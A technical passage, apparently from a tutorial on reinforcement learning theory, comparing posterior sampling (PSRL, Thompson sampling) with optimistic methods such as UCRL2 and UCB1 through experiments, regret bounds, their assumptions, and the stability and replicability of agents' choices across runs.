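The 2013 paper by Osband, Van Roy and Russo compares PSRL with UCRL2 in two kinds of environment. The first is RiverSwim, a row of six states. The agent starts at the left end, where it can collect a small reward. Swimming left always works, but swimming right is against the current and often fails. The right end gives a much larger reward, so the best policy is to keep swimming right. The second kind of environment has ten states and five actions, with rewards and transition probabilities drawn at random from PSRL's own prior.

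They ran each method 20 times for 10,000 steps, either with a reset every 20 steps or with no resets. The average total regret was:

| Environment | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, with resets | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random MDPs, with resets | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random MDPs, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

UCRL2's regret was about 6 to 34 times as high as PSRL's. The RiverSwim results are the stronger evidence, because PSRL had the advantage of a correct prior in the random MDPs. In the random MDPs without resets, UCRL2's regret was more than 11 per step, which would be impossible if rewards lay between 0 and 1. The standard version of UCRL2 assumes that they do, so the test may have been unfair to it.

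Osband and Van Roy (2017) measured how the difference grows with the size of the problem. They used chains of 2 to 100 states, and each episode had as many steps as the chain had states. The agent started at the left end, and only a policy of going right at every step earned anything on average. They ran each method with ten random seeds, for up to ten million episodes per run, and recorded how long the average regret per episode took to fall to 0.1.

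UCRL2's learning time grew roughly with the fifth power of the chain's length, and PSRL's grew roughly with the third power. Doubling the length therefore multiplied UCRL2's learning time by about 32 and PSRL's by about 8. PSRL learned the best policy in every run at every length, even though the chains were chosen to be difficult and not to suit its prior.

Shrinking the optimistic methods' confidence sets, to as little as 1 percent of their original size, sometimes sped up learning but didn't change how learning time grew with the chain's length. With the most aggressive settings, some runs never found the best policy. One optimistic method, BOLT, came close to PSRL on the chain but could do badly in highly random environments.

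### What a wrong prior does

The prior affects which actions the agent tries as well as what it believes. In the two-arm example, the agent saw five successes in ten pulls of arm 2. If it had started with Beta(1, 99) for that arm, which is what a uniform prior would become after 98 failures, its posterior would now be Beta(6, 104), with a mean of about 0.05. The chance of drawing a higher number for arm 2 than for arm 1 would be so small that in practice the agent would never pull arm 2 again, so it would not find out that its prior was wrong.

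An equally strong prior that is too high wastes many pulls, but those pulls eventually correct it. If the agent began with Beta(99, 1), its posterior for arm 2 is Beta(104, 6), with a mean of about 0.95, so it pulls arm 2 nearly every time. If half of those pulls succeed, the mean takes 380 pulls to fall to 0.60.

A vague prior can also hurt performance. Russo and colleagues simulated three advertisements whose click rates came from Beta(1, 50), Beta(1, 100) and Beta(1, 200) distributions, with means of about 2, 1 and 0.5 percent. Thompson sampling learned more slowly and had higher regret with a uniform prior, which has a mean of 50 percent, than with these distributions as priors.

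Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, bound how much a wrong prior can increase the agent's expected regret. If the prior never understates the probability of any environment by more than a factor of ten, expected regret is at most ten times what it would be if environments followed the prior. If the prior rules out an environment that could occur, the factor is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

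In the MDP experiments, PSRL coped well with priors that were wrong but vague. Osband, Van Roy and Russo found that it still learned RiverSwim quickly with a misspecified prior. On a ten-state chain, Osband and Van Roy varied the strength of the prior on transitions and the amount of reward noise the agent assumed, and results barely changed over several orders of magnitude. Some runs failed, but only when the agent assumed very little noise and so became confident about rewards too quickly. These results don't show that PSRL would cope with a strong, mistaken belief that the best action is bad.

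### Guarding against unlucky draws

An agent can guard against an unlucky draw by drawing several times and acting on the best result. In the example where arm 2 averages either 0.9 or 0.3, an agent that draws once overlooks a good arm 2 half the time. If it draws five times and keeps the highest value, it overlooks a good arm 2 only when all five draws are 0.3, which happens one time in 32. But if arm 2 is bad, the agent still pulls it in 31 cases out of 32, until it has enough data to learn that the arm is bad.

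The more draws the agent takes per arm, the more it behaves like an optimistic agent. With ten draws each from Beta(55, 37) and Beta(6, 6), the highest draw is typically about 0.68 for arm 1 and 0.71 for arm 2, so the agent now usually chooses arm 2, as UCB1 does.

An agent can also draw several MDPs from its posterior instead of one. Strens mentioned this option in 2000, and a later method called BOSS combines the sampled MDPs into one optimistic environment. Strens also warned that using several hypotheses at once might spoil the consistent exploration that comes from keeping one. When Osband and Van Roy tried different numbers of samples on their chains, extra samples took more computation and gave almost the same results as a single sample. Earlier work had found that extra samples helped, but Osband and Van Roy think this was because it compared them with a version of PSRL that resampled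 at every step. Extra samples may still be worthwhile where missing one opportunity would be a serious loss, which these experiments did not test.

### Has optimism caught up?

Osband and Van Roy expected that someone would specify an optimistic method that learns as efficiently as PSRL, though they had doubts about computing it. They did not test UCBVI in their experiments, and Bourel and colleagues had not yet tightened UCRL2's margins. The 2013 and 2017 comparisons therefore probably overstate the difference between sampling and the best optimistic methods.

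Optimism now has stronger proven guarantees than posterior sampling in at least one area, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly instead of building a model of the environment. According to *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025), the best optimistic Q-learning method has a regret bound that grows in proportion to the length of an episode, which matches the known lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. The bound for the paper's own sampling method grows with the square of the length.

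In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, however, a simple version of their sampling method had lower regret on a chain environment than an optimistic Q-learning algorithm from 2018. They call these experiments preliminary, and the comparison they plot does not include the optimistic method with the best bound. The gap in proven guarantees has closed and in this case reversed, but it is still unclear whether the best optimistic methods now match sampling in practice.

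## What do the regret guarantees promise?

A regret guarantee is a theorem that sets an upper limit on regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns. In most of these theorems, for both optimism and posterior sampling, regret after T steps is at most √T times a factor that depends on the size of the environment and, weakly, on T. If a run is a hundred times as long, the limit on total regret is about ten times as high, so the limit on average loss per step falls to about a tenth.

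### Splitting regret in two

Proofs for optimistic methods mostly follow one plan, which Osband and Van Roy set out for tasks with episodes of H steps. An episode's regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the agent's policy, both in the true environment. The proof adds a third number, the value of the agent's policy in the optimistic world that the agent imagines:

regret = (value of the best policy − imagined value) + (imagined value − true value of the agent's policy)

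The left bracket is the optimism part and the right bracket is the estimation part.

Suppose the cleaning robot has cleaned the hallway only a few times, and its data still allow a reward of 0.9 per step there. It has never pushed the door, so its data also allow that the door always opens and that cleaning the kitchen gives a reward of 1 per step. If both were true, pushing once and then cleaning the kitchen would earn 4, and cleaning the hallway for all five steps would earn 4.5, so the robot stays in the hallway. It actually earns 1 there, while the best policy earns 3.075. The optimism part is 3.075 − 4.5 = −1.425 and the estimation part is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, which add up to the regret of 2.075.

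The optimism part can't be above zero as long as the confidence set contains the true environment, because the agent picked the highest value it could find anywhere in the set, and the best policy in the true environment was one of the candidates. An optimistic agent's regret in an episode is therefore at most the amount by which it overestimates the value of its own policy.

### Counting visits

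The robot's estimation part of 3.5 comes from five steps, each overrated by 0.7. In an MDP, each step can add an error about the reward and an error about where the action leads. Osband and colleagues show that the expected estimation part is the sum of these one-step errors along the path the agent actually takes, so an error adds to it only where the agent is also collecting data.

Each error is limited by a margin that shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier tries of that action in that state. If the margin were exactly 1/√N, then n tries would add up to

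1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n.

Ten thousand tries would add up to less than 200, an average of less than 0.02 each. With S states and A actions, the total over all state-action pairs is largest when the agent spreads its T steps evenly among them, and is then at most 2√(SAT). For 20 states, 4 actions and a million steps, this bound is about 17,900.

The agent doesn't update its policy at every step, so its margins lag behind its data. UCRL2's doubling rule keeps the lag small, because no state-action pair's count can more than double before the next update. With episodes of a fixed length H, the lag matters only for pairs that the agent has tried at most H times. Osband and colleagues show that these cases account for fewer than 2H steps per pair.

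The real margins are larger than 1/√N. UCRL2's transition margin, for example, has an extra factor of √S. An error about the next state also adds more regret when some states are much better than others. With episodes, the values of two states differ by at most H. Without resets, the limit is the diameter D, the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route. An agent in a bad state can reach a good one within D steps on average, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step. Multiplying √(SAT) by √S and D gives DS√(AT), which is UCRL2's regret bound up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

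### Why the proof also works for PSRL

A PSRL agent may sample an environment that is worse than the true one, so the optimism part of its regret can be positive. But if the prior is right, this part is zero on average, because the true and sampled environments then have the same distribution given the data.

For example, suppose the robot's posterior gives equal probability to a door that opens half the time and one that never opens. The best policy earns 3.075 with the first door and 1 with the second. With probability 1/4, the real door is the first but the robot draws the second, and the optimism part is 3.075 − 1 = 2.075. The reverse is equally likely and gives −2.075. Otherwise the robot draws the real door, and the optimism part is zero.

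The proof uses a confidence set to bound the estimation part, but the PSRL agent never computes one. Because the data determine the set, the sampled world falls outside it exactly as often as the true one does. When both are inside, each is within one margin of the data, so they are within two margins of each other. The proof can then count visits as before.

Osband and Van Roy turned this into a general theorem in 2017. Suppose that in every environment of some class, an optimistic method's regret is at most f(S, A, H, T, δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the proof follows the plan above. Then, if the true environment comes from the agent's prior,

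Bayesian regret of PSRL ≤ 2 × f(S, A, H, T, 1/T) + 2.

Bayesian regret is regret averaged over chance events and over environments drawn from the prior. The theorem also covers optimistic methods that nobody has invented yet or would take too long to compute, since PSRL doesn't have to run them.

Osband and Van Roy summarise this as PSRL performing within a factor of two of such methods. But the theorem compares PSRL with the bound proved for an optimistic method, and the method may do much better than that bound. Goo and Hong (2026) point out in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem also doesn't cover the optimistic method UCBVI. UCBVI adds bonuses to values, and the resulting values need not be the best values of any single world in a confidence set.

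### The bounds side by side

The first PSRL bound, from 2013, grows like HS√(AT) and holds for any prior. In 2017, Osband and Van Roy reduced the factor S to √S, but only for priors that give each state-action pair's transition probabilities an independent Dirichlet distribution. They conjectured that the true rate is lower still, √(HSAT).

For tasks without resets, *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2017) announced a worst-case bound, which holds for every environment in a stated class. The bound grew like D√(SAT) in long runs. Unlike plain PSRL, their method draws roughly S sets of transition probabilities from a widened posterior for each well-tried state-action pair, then plans as if it could choose the most favourable set. The journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the bound as DS√(AT), which is √S times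 larger and no better than UCRL2's.

Goo and Hong, in a preprint from September 2026, study plain PSRL with one draw per episode. They allow any prior, including one in which a stiff door makes a dirty kitchen more likely. They assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length H, rewards between 0 and 1, exact draws from the posterior and exact planning. The rules may differ between the steps of an episode, so the door could be easier to open at step one than at step four. There is then up to H times as much to learn, and the lowest achievable regret is higher.

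The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Setting | Kind of regret | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues | No resets | Worst-case | DS√(AT) |
| Optimistic posterior sampling, Agrawal and Jia | No resets | Worst-case | DS√(AT); D√(SAT) in the 2017 version |
| Lower limit for any method | No resets | Worst-case | √(DSAT) |
| UCBVI, simple bonus, Azar and colleagues | Episodes | Worst-case | H√(SAT) |
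| UCBVI, second bonus | Episodes | Worst-case | √(HSAT) |
| PSRL, 2013, any prior | Episodes | Bayesian | HS√(AT) |
| PSRL, 2017, independent Dirichlet priors | Episodes | Bayesian | H√(SAT) |
| Lower limit for any method | Episodes | Worst-case | √(HSAT) |
| PSRL, Goo and Hong, any prior | Episodes, rules may differ by step | Bayesian | H√(SAT) |
| Lower limit for any method | Episodes, rules may differ by step | Worst-case and worst prior | H√(SAT) |

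The lower limits are theorems too. For any learning method, there is some environment in which it loses at least this much. The √T arises because actions that are almost equally good are hard to tell apart. If the average rewards of two actions differ by 0.001, telling them apart takes on the order of a million tries. An agent with only a million steps may choose the worse action about half the time and so lose about 500 in total reward.

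For UCRL2, the upper and lower rates differ by a factor of √(DS), or about 14 with 20 states and a diameter of 10. Agrawal and Jia report that Zhang and Ji have since closed this gap with an algorithm that is inefficient to run. With its second bonus, UCBVI matches the lower rate for episodic problems, but Azar and colleagues' proof requires T to be at least H³S³A, which is 32 million steps for 20 states, 4 actions and ten-step episodes.

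PSRL was harder to analyse because a single draw determines both where actions lead and how valuable those destinations are. UCBVI's proof can use a narrow margin because it measures errors against one fixed set of values. A margin that covers every possible set of values is wider by a factor of √S. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled world and the true one with the observed frequencies, using each world's own values. One mismatch term still contains the extra √S. They show that this term shrinks along with the agent's errors and regret, so it affects the bound only in short runs.

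The result is only weeks old, so it makes sense to wait for others to check it. Goo and Hong recount that a 2022 analysis of posterior sampling rested on an incorrect proof, which other researchers later corrected.

### What an average over environments leaves out

A worst-case regret bound implies the same bound on Bayesian regret, for any prior over the environments it covers. A bound on Bayesian regret doesn't imply the same worst-case bound. If a prior gives equal probability to 1,000 environments, the Bayesian regret can be 100 even when the regret is 100,000 in one environment and zero in the rest.

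If the true environment has prior probability p, the agent's expected regret there is at most the Bayesian bound divided by p. When p is one in a thousand, this limit is a thousand times higher than the Bayesian bound. Since the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, guaranteeing the same regret per step then takes about a million times as many steps. Osband and colleagues use this argument to show that PSRL's regret per step goes to zero in any family of environments that the prior doesn't rule out, but they don't get a rate that holds for all families at once.

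Many priors give every individual environment a probability of zero. A uniform prior over the door's chance of opening, for example, gives zero probability to any exact value, such as 0.5. The bound then limits the robot's average regret over a range of doors, such as those that open 45 to 55 percent of the time, but does not limit its regret on the actual door.

Goo and Hong's theorem holds for every prior, but it is not a worst-case guarantee because it assumes that the environment is drawn from the same prior the agent uses. If that prior put all its weight on one environment, the agent would know the environment from the start and have no regret. A worst-case guarantee requires an agent with one fixed prior to do well in every environment, including those its prior makes unlikely.

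*Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody has proved such a guarantee for plain PSRL. The known worst-case results that match the lower limits apply to variants with added optimism. For example, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) widens the posterior so that a draw has at least a fixed chance of being optimistic, and then follows UCBVI's proof. UCRL2 and UCBVI therefore have a kind of guarantee that plain PSRL currently lacks. The lack of a proof doesn't mean that PSRL does badly in unlikely environments, and it usually did well in the experiments with vague priors.

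### Putting numbers into UCRL2's bound

Jaksch and colleagues state their bound with its constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, UCRL2's regret is at most

34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ))

for every T above 1 and any starting state. Take an environment with 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, and allow a failure probability of 5 percent. After a million steps, the bound is about 56 million. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can't lose much more than 1 per step on average even if it does everything wrong. A limit of 56 million on a loss of about one million at most guarantees nothing.

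The bound first drops below T at about 4.7 billion steps, which would take 148 years at one step per second. It guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step only after about 556 billion steps. The theorem sets no limit on the loss in the remaining 5 percent of cases.

UCBVI's bounds also start very high. For the original two-room robot, with the simpler bonus and the same failure probability, the regret bound drops below 1 per step only after about 80 million steps, or 16 million episodes.

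These figures reflect conservative proofs, and the algorithms usually do much better. RiverSwim has six states in a row, so its diameter is at least 5 and UCRL2's bound for 10,000 steps is at least 500,000. In a test of that length without resets, UCRL2's average regret was 3,640. With fixed episodes, PSRL and a modified UCRL2 have bounds of the same order, HS√(AT), but PSRL had far lower regret on RiverSwim.

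Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every algorithm, there is an environment with expected regret of at least 0.015 × √(DSAT), provided that there are at least ten states and ten actions and the diameter and T are large enough. With 20 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 30 and a million steps, this is about 1,160, while UCRL2's upper bound is about 264 million. The two theorems therefore allow worst-case regret anywhere from about 0.1 percent of the maximum possible to the maximum itself.

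The bounds are useful mainly for showing how difficulty grows with the size of a problem. UCRL2's bound doubles when either the diameter or the number of states doubles, and rises by about 40 percent when the number of actions doubles. A designer can use this to decide which simplification would help a proof most, but not to predict how much reward a particular agent will lose.

### Bounds for a single environment

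If one policy is clearly better than the rest, regret can grow with the logarithm of T instead of its square root. Jaksch and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for UCRL2. Its main term is

34² × D² × S² × A × ln T / g,

where g is the difference in average reward between the best and the second-best policy. For the environment above with g = 0.1, this term stays above T until about 45 billion steps. The better growth rate therefore gives no usable guarantee until even later.

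Regret has a lower limit here too. Boone and colleagues restate it using "confusing environments", which match the true environment wherever its best policy goes but have a different best policy. Suppose arm 1 succeeds 60 percent of the time and arm 2 succeeds 50 percent. In a confusing environment, arm 1 is the same and arm 2 succeeds slightly more than 60 percent of the time. Pulling arm 1 can never rule this out, so the agent has to keep pulling arm 2.

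How often the agent must pull arm 2 depends on how much each pull reveals. In the theorem, this is given by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two probability distributions. For success rates of 50 and 60 percent, it is about 0.0204. An agent whose regret grows slowly in every environment must, in the long run, pull arm 2 at least ln T / 0.0204 times on average. For a million rounds, that is about 680 pulls and a regret of 68. The formula behind UCB1's guarantee allows up to about 11,000 pulls.

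In MDPs, finding the exploration policy that reaches the lower limit is generally intractable. Boone and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a variant of PSRL that uses the random draw only to decide whether to explore. Before each episode, the agent checks whether the best policy for the sampled world is also best under its current estimates. If it is, the agent exploits. Otherwise, it spends the episode on a fixed exploration policy that sometimes tries everything. The variant also forces a small number of exploration episodes, which simplifies the proof.

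Regret then provably grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes in each environment that has a unique best policy. This result holds for a fixed environment under a uniform prior, so it doesn't average over environments as a Bayesian bound does. But it applies only in the long run, and the size of the regret depends on how informative the chosen exploration policy is and how much reward it gives up.

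### What the proofs take for granted

Every bound in the table assumes that the agent's model can represent the true environment. This means that the agent knows the lists of states and actions, and that the next state depends only on the current state and action (and, in Goo and Hong's setting, on the step of the episode). If the robot's owner loses patience after several pushes, as in the earlier example, the robot's data don't come from any environment in the confidence set. The first step of the proof, dropping the optimism part, is then unjustified. A Bayesian bound also assumes that the environment is drawn from the agent's prior.

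Some proofs don't need a finite list of states. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) bounds the Bayesian regret of PSRL for systems whose states are lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds. The prior on how the system moves is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. The bound grows like H√(γT), where γ measures how much the observations are expected to reveal about the dynamics. Flynn and colleagues note that the usual comparison with optimism requires a bounded set of candidate systems, which rules out this prior. Their proof avoids this requirement but assumes a known, bounded reward function and random noise of a known size.

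The guarantees also require the environment to stay the same. Jaksch and colleagues adapt UCRL2 to an environment that changes a limited number of times by having the agent discard its data and restart on a schedule. With ten different periods in a million steps, the agent restarts about 460 times. The schedule depends on the number of changes, so the designer must know an upper limit on that number in advance, and regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. They also cite a result by Yu and colleagues that an opponent who sets rewards in response to the learner's past behaviour can make the learner's loss grow in proportion to T. This is a concern for any agent whose overseers adapt to it.

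Finally, the agent must be able to recover from mistakes. If it can't leave some state, the diameter is infinite and so is UCRL2's bound. The episodic bounds avoid this by assuming that somebody resets the environment every H steps, whatever the agent has done to it.

### What total regret leaves open

Even where a bound is low enough to be informative, it limits only the total loss. After a trillion steps in the example above, UCRL2's bound is about 75 billion, or 0.075 per step. An agent could stay within it by losing 0.075 at every step, or by behaving perfectly for 925 billion steps and then doing the worst possible thing at each of the remaining 75 billion. UCRL2's bound holds at every point in the run, so it prevents large losses from coming too early, but it allows them later.

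Some theorems limit the number of poor decisions, meaning actions that are worse than the best by more than a stated tolerance, instead of the total loss. These sample-complexity bounds still don't determine when the poor decisions happen. Osband and Van Roy note that the best regret bounds imply the best sample-complexity bounds, while the reverse implication gives only a weaker regret bound.

Regret also doesn't distinguish between policies that earn the same reward. Suppose the kitchen has a second entrance, past a shelf of glasses, that is as quick as the door. If the reward doesn't include a penalty for broken glasses, a robot that always takes the door and one that always squeezes past the shelf both have zero regret. The designer can add that penalty, but only if they anticipate the breakages.

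An agent with low regret in every environment has to keep experimenting. The number of times it must pull arm 2 grows with ln T, so it keeps returning to poor arms, as UCB1 does. The theorem sets a lower bound on the average number of these pulls, but the rounds in which they happen depend on the algorithm and on chance.

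## Would the same agent behave the same way twice?

An observer who knows an optimistic agent's algorithm and data can predict its next action with certainty if the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule. In the earlier example, where arm 2 had the lower average but far fewer pulls, UCB1 is certain to pull arm 2. For a Thompson sampling agent with the same data, the best prediction is arm 1, and it will be wrong one time in four.

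A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator and determines all its output. If the observer has the agent's seed, they can repeat its draws and predict which arm it will choose next, so posterior sampling becomes as predictable as optimism.

Even an agent whose behaviour is predictable can act differently from run to run, because the rewards it receives differ. The two methods also differ in repeatability, meaning how consistent the agent's behaviour is across runs.

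### Two arms that are equally good

In *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) simulated two arms with the same success rate. They ran UCB1 and Thompson sampling 20,000 times each, for 10,000 pulls per run, and recorded the share of pulls going to arm 1. Under UCB1, the shares clustered around one half. Under Thompson sampling, they were spread from almost zero to almost one. In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) repeated the Thompson sampling test with success rates of 0.5 and runs of 5,000 pulls. The number of pulls of arm 1 again spread over essentially the whole range.

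The case where both arms always pay 1 shows how this happens. Suppose a Thompson sampling agent starts from uniform priors and has pulled arm 1 n₁ times and arm 2 n₂ times. Its posteriors are Beta(n₁ + 1, 1) and Beta(n₂ + 1, 1). A draw from Beta(m, 1) has the same distribution as the highest of m random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent therefore behaves as if it gave n₁ + 1 random numbers to arm 1 and n₂ + 1 to arm 2, then pulled the arm with the highest number of all. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so

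probability of pulling arm 1 = (n₁ + 1) / (n₁ + n₂ + 2).

The agent is equally likely to pull either arm first. If it pulls arm 1, the probability that its second pull is also arm 1 rises to 2/3, and if it pulls arm 1 again, the probability for the third pull is 3/4. The agent favours whichever arm it happened to try more, although the two are identical.

Any particular order of n pulls in which arm 1 gets k of them has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, the product of the probabilities of the separate pulls. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability that arm 1 gets k pulls is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. Over 10,000 rounds, arm 1 is as likely to get no pulls as 5,000 or 10,000. In about one run out of five, one of the arms gets less than a tenth of the pulls.

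If both arms always pay 0, then by a similar argument the agent picks arm 1 with probability (n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 2). The agent now favours the arm it has tried less, and Kalvit and Zeevi prove that the split settles at one half. In their simulations, the distribution of splits flattened quickly as the shared success rate rose from zero. UCB1 divides its pulls evenly in both extreme cases, because the averages are always equal and the less-tried arm has the larger bonus.

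### Where UCB's split settles

Kalvit and Zeevi prove that the share of pulls UCB gives to each of two arms approaches a fixed value, however large or small the gap between them. A short calculation gives that value. Each pull reduces an arm's bonus, so the two scores stay close together. If we set them equal and ignore chance errors in the averages, the better arm's share λ after n pulls satisfies

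1/√(1 − λ) − 1/√λ = gap × √(n / (2 ln n)).

After 10,000 pulls, the better arm's share is about 58 percent for a gap of 0.01, 72 percent for a gap of 0.03 and 91 percent for a gap of 0.1. The share depends on how the gap compares with √(ln n / n), which is about 0.03 here. In the limit, the better arm gets half the pulls if the gap is much smaller than this, nearly all of them if it is much larger, and a fixed share in between if the two are of similar size.

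Actual runs vary around these values, and the variation shrinks very slowly. Kalvit and Zeevi derive a convergence rate of √(ln ln n / ln n), which falls only from 0.49 at ten thousand pulls to 0.35 at a trillion. They suspect that the wide scatter in simulations led earlier researchers to conjecture, wrongly, that no fixed limit exists.

If two arms each succeed half the time, a rough calculation that allows for chance errors in the scores puts the standard deviation of arm 1's share at about 8 percentage points after 10,000 pulls. Arm 1 would get between a third and two thirds of the pulls in most runs. If every split were equally likely, the standard deviation would be 29 points.

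### Sampling stability

Statisticians have a name for what UCB1 does here. An algorithm has sampling stability if, for each arm, there is a fixed number n*(T) such that

(pulls of the arm in T rounds) / n*(T) → 1 in probability as T grows,

and n*(T) itself grows without limit. The fixed number can depend on the environment but not on luck. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, trace the condition to work by Lai and Wei in 1982.

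Stability also affects what an overseer can learn from the agent's records. When an algorithm is stable, an arm's average reward over a long run behaves almost as if the number of pulls had been fixed beforehand, so the usual confidence intervals are valid. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) reports that in simulations of Thompson sampling with two equal arms, these intervals contained the true average less often than they should. An overseer who relied on them would be overconfident about how good each action is.

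Some improvements to UCB1 destroy its stability. With a fixed number of arms, UCB1's worst-case regret grows like √(T ln T), while the lowest achievable rate is √T. Algorithms that achieve this lower rate are called minimax-optimal. Praharaj and Khamaru prove that nine minimax-optimal variants of UCB are unstable. The best known, MOSS, replaces UCB1's bonus with

√(max{0, ln(T / (K n))} / n),

where K is the number of arms and n is the number of pulls of this arm. In a run of 10,000 rounds with two arms, MOSS's bonus is about 0.0075 after 4,000 pulls of an arm and zero after 5,000. If the arm succeeds half the time, the chance error in its average after 4,000 pulls is typically about 0.008. UCB1's bonus at that point is about 0.067, large enough to outweigh the error and send the agent back to the less-tried arm. Under MOSS, the error is as large as the bonus, so luck has a lasting effect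 on which arm the agent prefers.

Han (2026) finds in *Thompson Sampling* that the same principle explains when Thompson sampling is stable. Han studies a version that draws each arm's value from a normal distribution. The number of times an arm is pulled settles if the arm is inferior or is the only best arm. For an inferior arm, it settles at about 2σ² ln T / gap², where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With σ and the gap both equal to 1, that is about 18 pulls in 10,000 rounds. If two or more arms tie for best, the split of pulls among them remains random however long the run. Han leaves open how to characterise stability in general when rewards are 0 or 1.

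Exact ties may be rare, but a near-tie has much the same effect in a run of limited length. Kalvit and Zeevi note that other versions of Thompson sampling still give widely varying splits when the gap is about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 pulls. The agent would settle on the better arm only in a much longer run.

### Making Thompson sampling steadier

When two arms tie for best, one will have a higher average observed reward by chance. In Thompson sampling with normal distributions, this lead is typically about one standard deviation of the difference between the two values the agent draws to choose an arm. If arm 1 leads by that much, the agent pulls it 84 percent of the time. If arm 2 leads by the same amount in another run, the agent pulls arm 1 only 16 percent of the time. Averages over thousands of pulls change slowly, so an early lead can last.

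Halder and colleagues reduce this effect by multiplying the variance of each draw by a factor γ. In one simulation of 10,000 rounds, γ was about 9.7. With the same lead, arm 1 would then have a 63 percent chance of being chosen instead of 84 percent. As γ grows, each choice between the tied arms becomes more like a fair coin toss, which makes the overall split more repeatable.

They prove that their method is stable when at most two arms tie for best. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) extends the result to any fixed number of tied arms. It shows that γ can grow as slowly as the designer likes, as long as it grows without limit as runs get longer. It also proves stability for a second method, which keeps the variance unchanged and adds a bonus like UCB's to the centre of the distribution used for each draw.

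Both changes make the agent more optimistic, so it tries inferior arms more often. Yan and Zhong's formula for the number of pulls of an inferior arm under the first method is 2γ ln(T/γ) / gap². With γ at 9.7 and a gap of 1, this gives about 135 pulls in 10,000 rounds, compared with 18 for ordinary Thompson sampling. Halder and colleagues prove a limit on regret that is also about γ times the limit for the ordinary method.

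### The trade-off between regret and instability

No algorithm can avoid paying something for steadier behaviour. Chen and Lu measure instability by the largest standard deviation of any arm's number of pulls. They prove that, in long runs,

worst-case regret × worst-case instability ≥ C × T^(3/2),

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the algorithm. The theorem covers algorithms whose worst-case regret per round shrinks to zero, with mild conditions on how they treat identical arms.

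The proof starts from how often, on average, the agent pulls the inferior of two arms. In a run of 10,000 rounds with no gap between the arms' mean rewards, each arm gets 5,000 pulls on average. To keep regret low, the agent must pull the inferior arm much less often as soon as there is a gap. Suppose it pulls that arm 3,000 times on average when the gap is 0.014. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, 5,000 pulls are too few to tell this gap reliably from no gap. In some runs with equal arms, the data will therefore look as if one arm were worse, and the agent will pull that arm only about 3,000 times. The faster the agent responds to small gaps, the more its behaviour varies when the arms are equal.

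A minimax-optimal algorithm has worst-case regret proportional to √T, so its worst-case instability must be proportional to T. Chen and Lu conclude that no such algorithm can have sampling stability, which answers a question that Praharaj and Khamaru left open. UCB1 is barely stable, since its pull counts vary by at least the order of T/√(ln T) in the worst case.

Ignoring constants, if an algorithm has a worst-case regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, its pull counts can vary between runs by around a million. Reducing that variation to about 32,000, or 3 percent of the rounds, raises the worst-case regret to about 32,000. An agent that pulls the arms in strict rotation has no variation, but it learns nothing.

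*Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Ye and Zhong, August 2026) proves the same limit for runs of any length, as long as worst-case regret stays below a fixed fraction of the maximum possible. The constant in this limit does not depend on the number of arms, K. The paper also presents an algorithm that comes within a factor of about ln K of the limit. The algorithm is a form of UCB in which pulling an arm never raises its score, and an extra term favours less-tried arms. By setting the strength of this term, the designer chooses how much regret to accept for steadier behaviour.

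Instability is a different problem from the rare runs in which some algorithms incur very high regret. Chen and Lu point out that the most severe of these runs occur when one arm is clearly worse, and that a designer can make them much rarer with little increase in average regret. Instability is greatest when the arms are nearly equal, and reducing it increases average regret substantially.

### Replicable algorithms

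Sampling stability concerns only how often the agent pulls each arm. *Replicable Bandits* (Esfandiari, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard. Two runs of the agent share a random seed but receive independent rewards from the same arms. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if both runs choose exactly the same sequence of arms with probability at least 1 − ρ.

This would help an overseer predict what an agent will do. They could run a replicable agent in a rehearsal, then reuse the seed in a real environment with the same reward distributions. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the agent would make the same choices in the same order.

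Neither UCB nor Thompson sampling meets this standard. Komiyama, Ito and colleagues explain in *Replicability is Asymptotically Free in Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) that UCB compares scores in every round, so a small change in the first few rewards can alter everything that follows. A shared seed doesn't solve the problem for Thompson sampling, because different rewards lead to different posteriors.

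Replicable algorithms make far fewer decisions. The simplest one that Komiyama and colleagues propose pulls every arm equally often in increasingly long phases. At the end of each phase, it checks whether the best arm leads the second-best by more than a threshold. If so, it pulls the leading arm for the rest of the run. Otherwise, it starts another phase. Two runs can start to pull different arms only after one of these checks.

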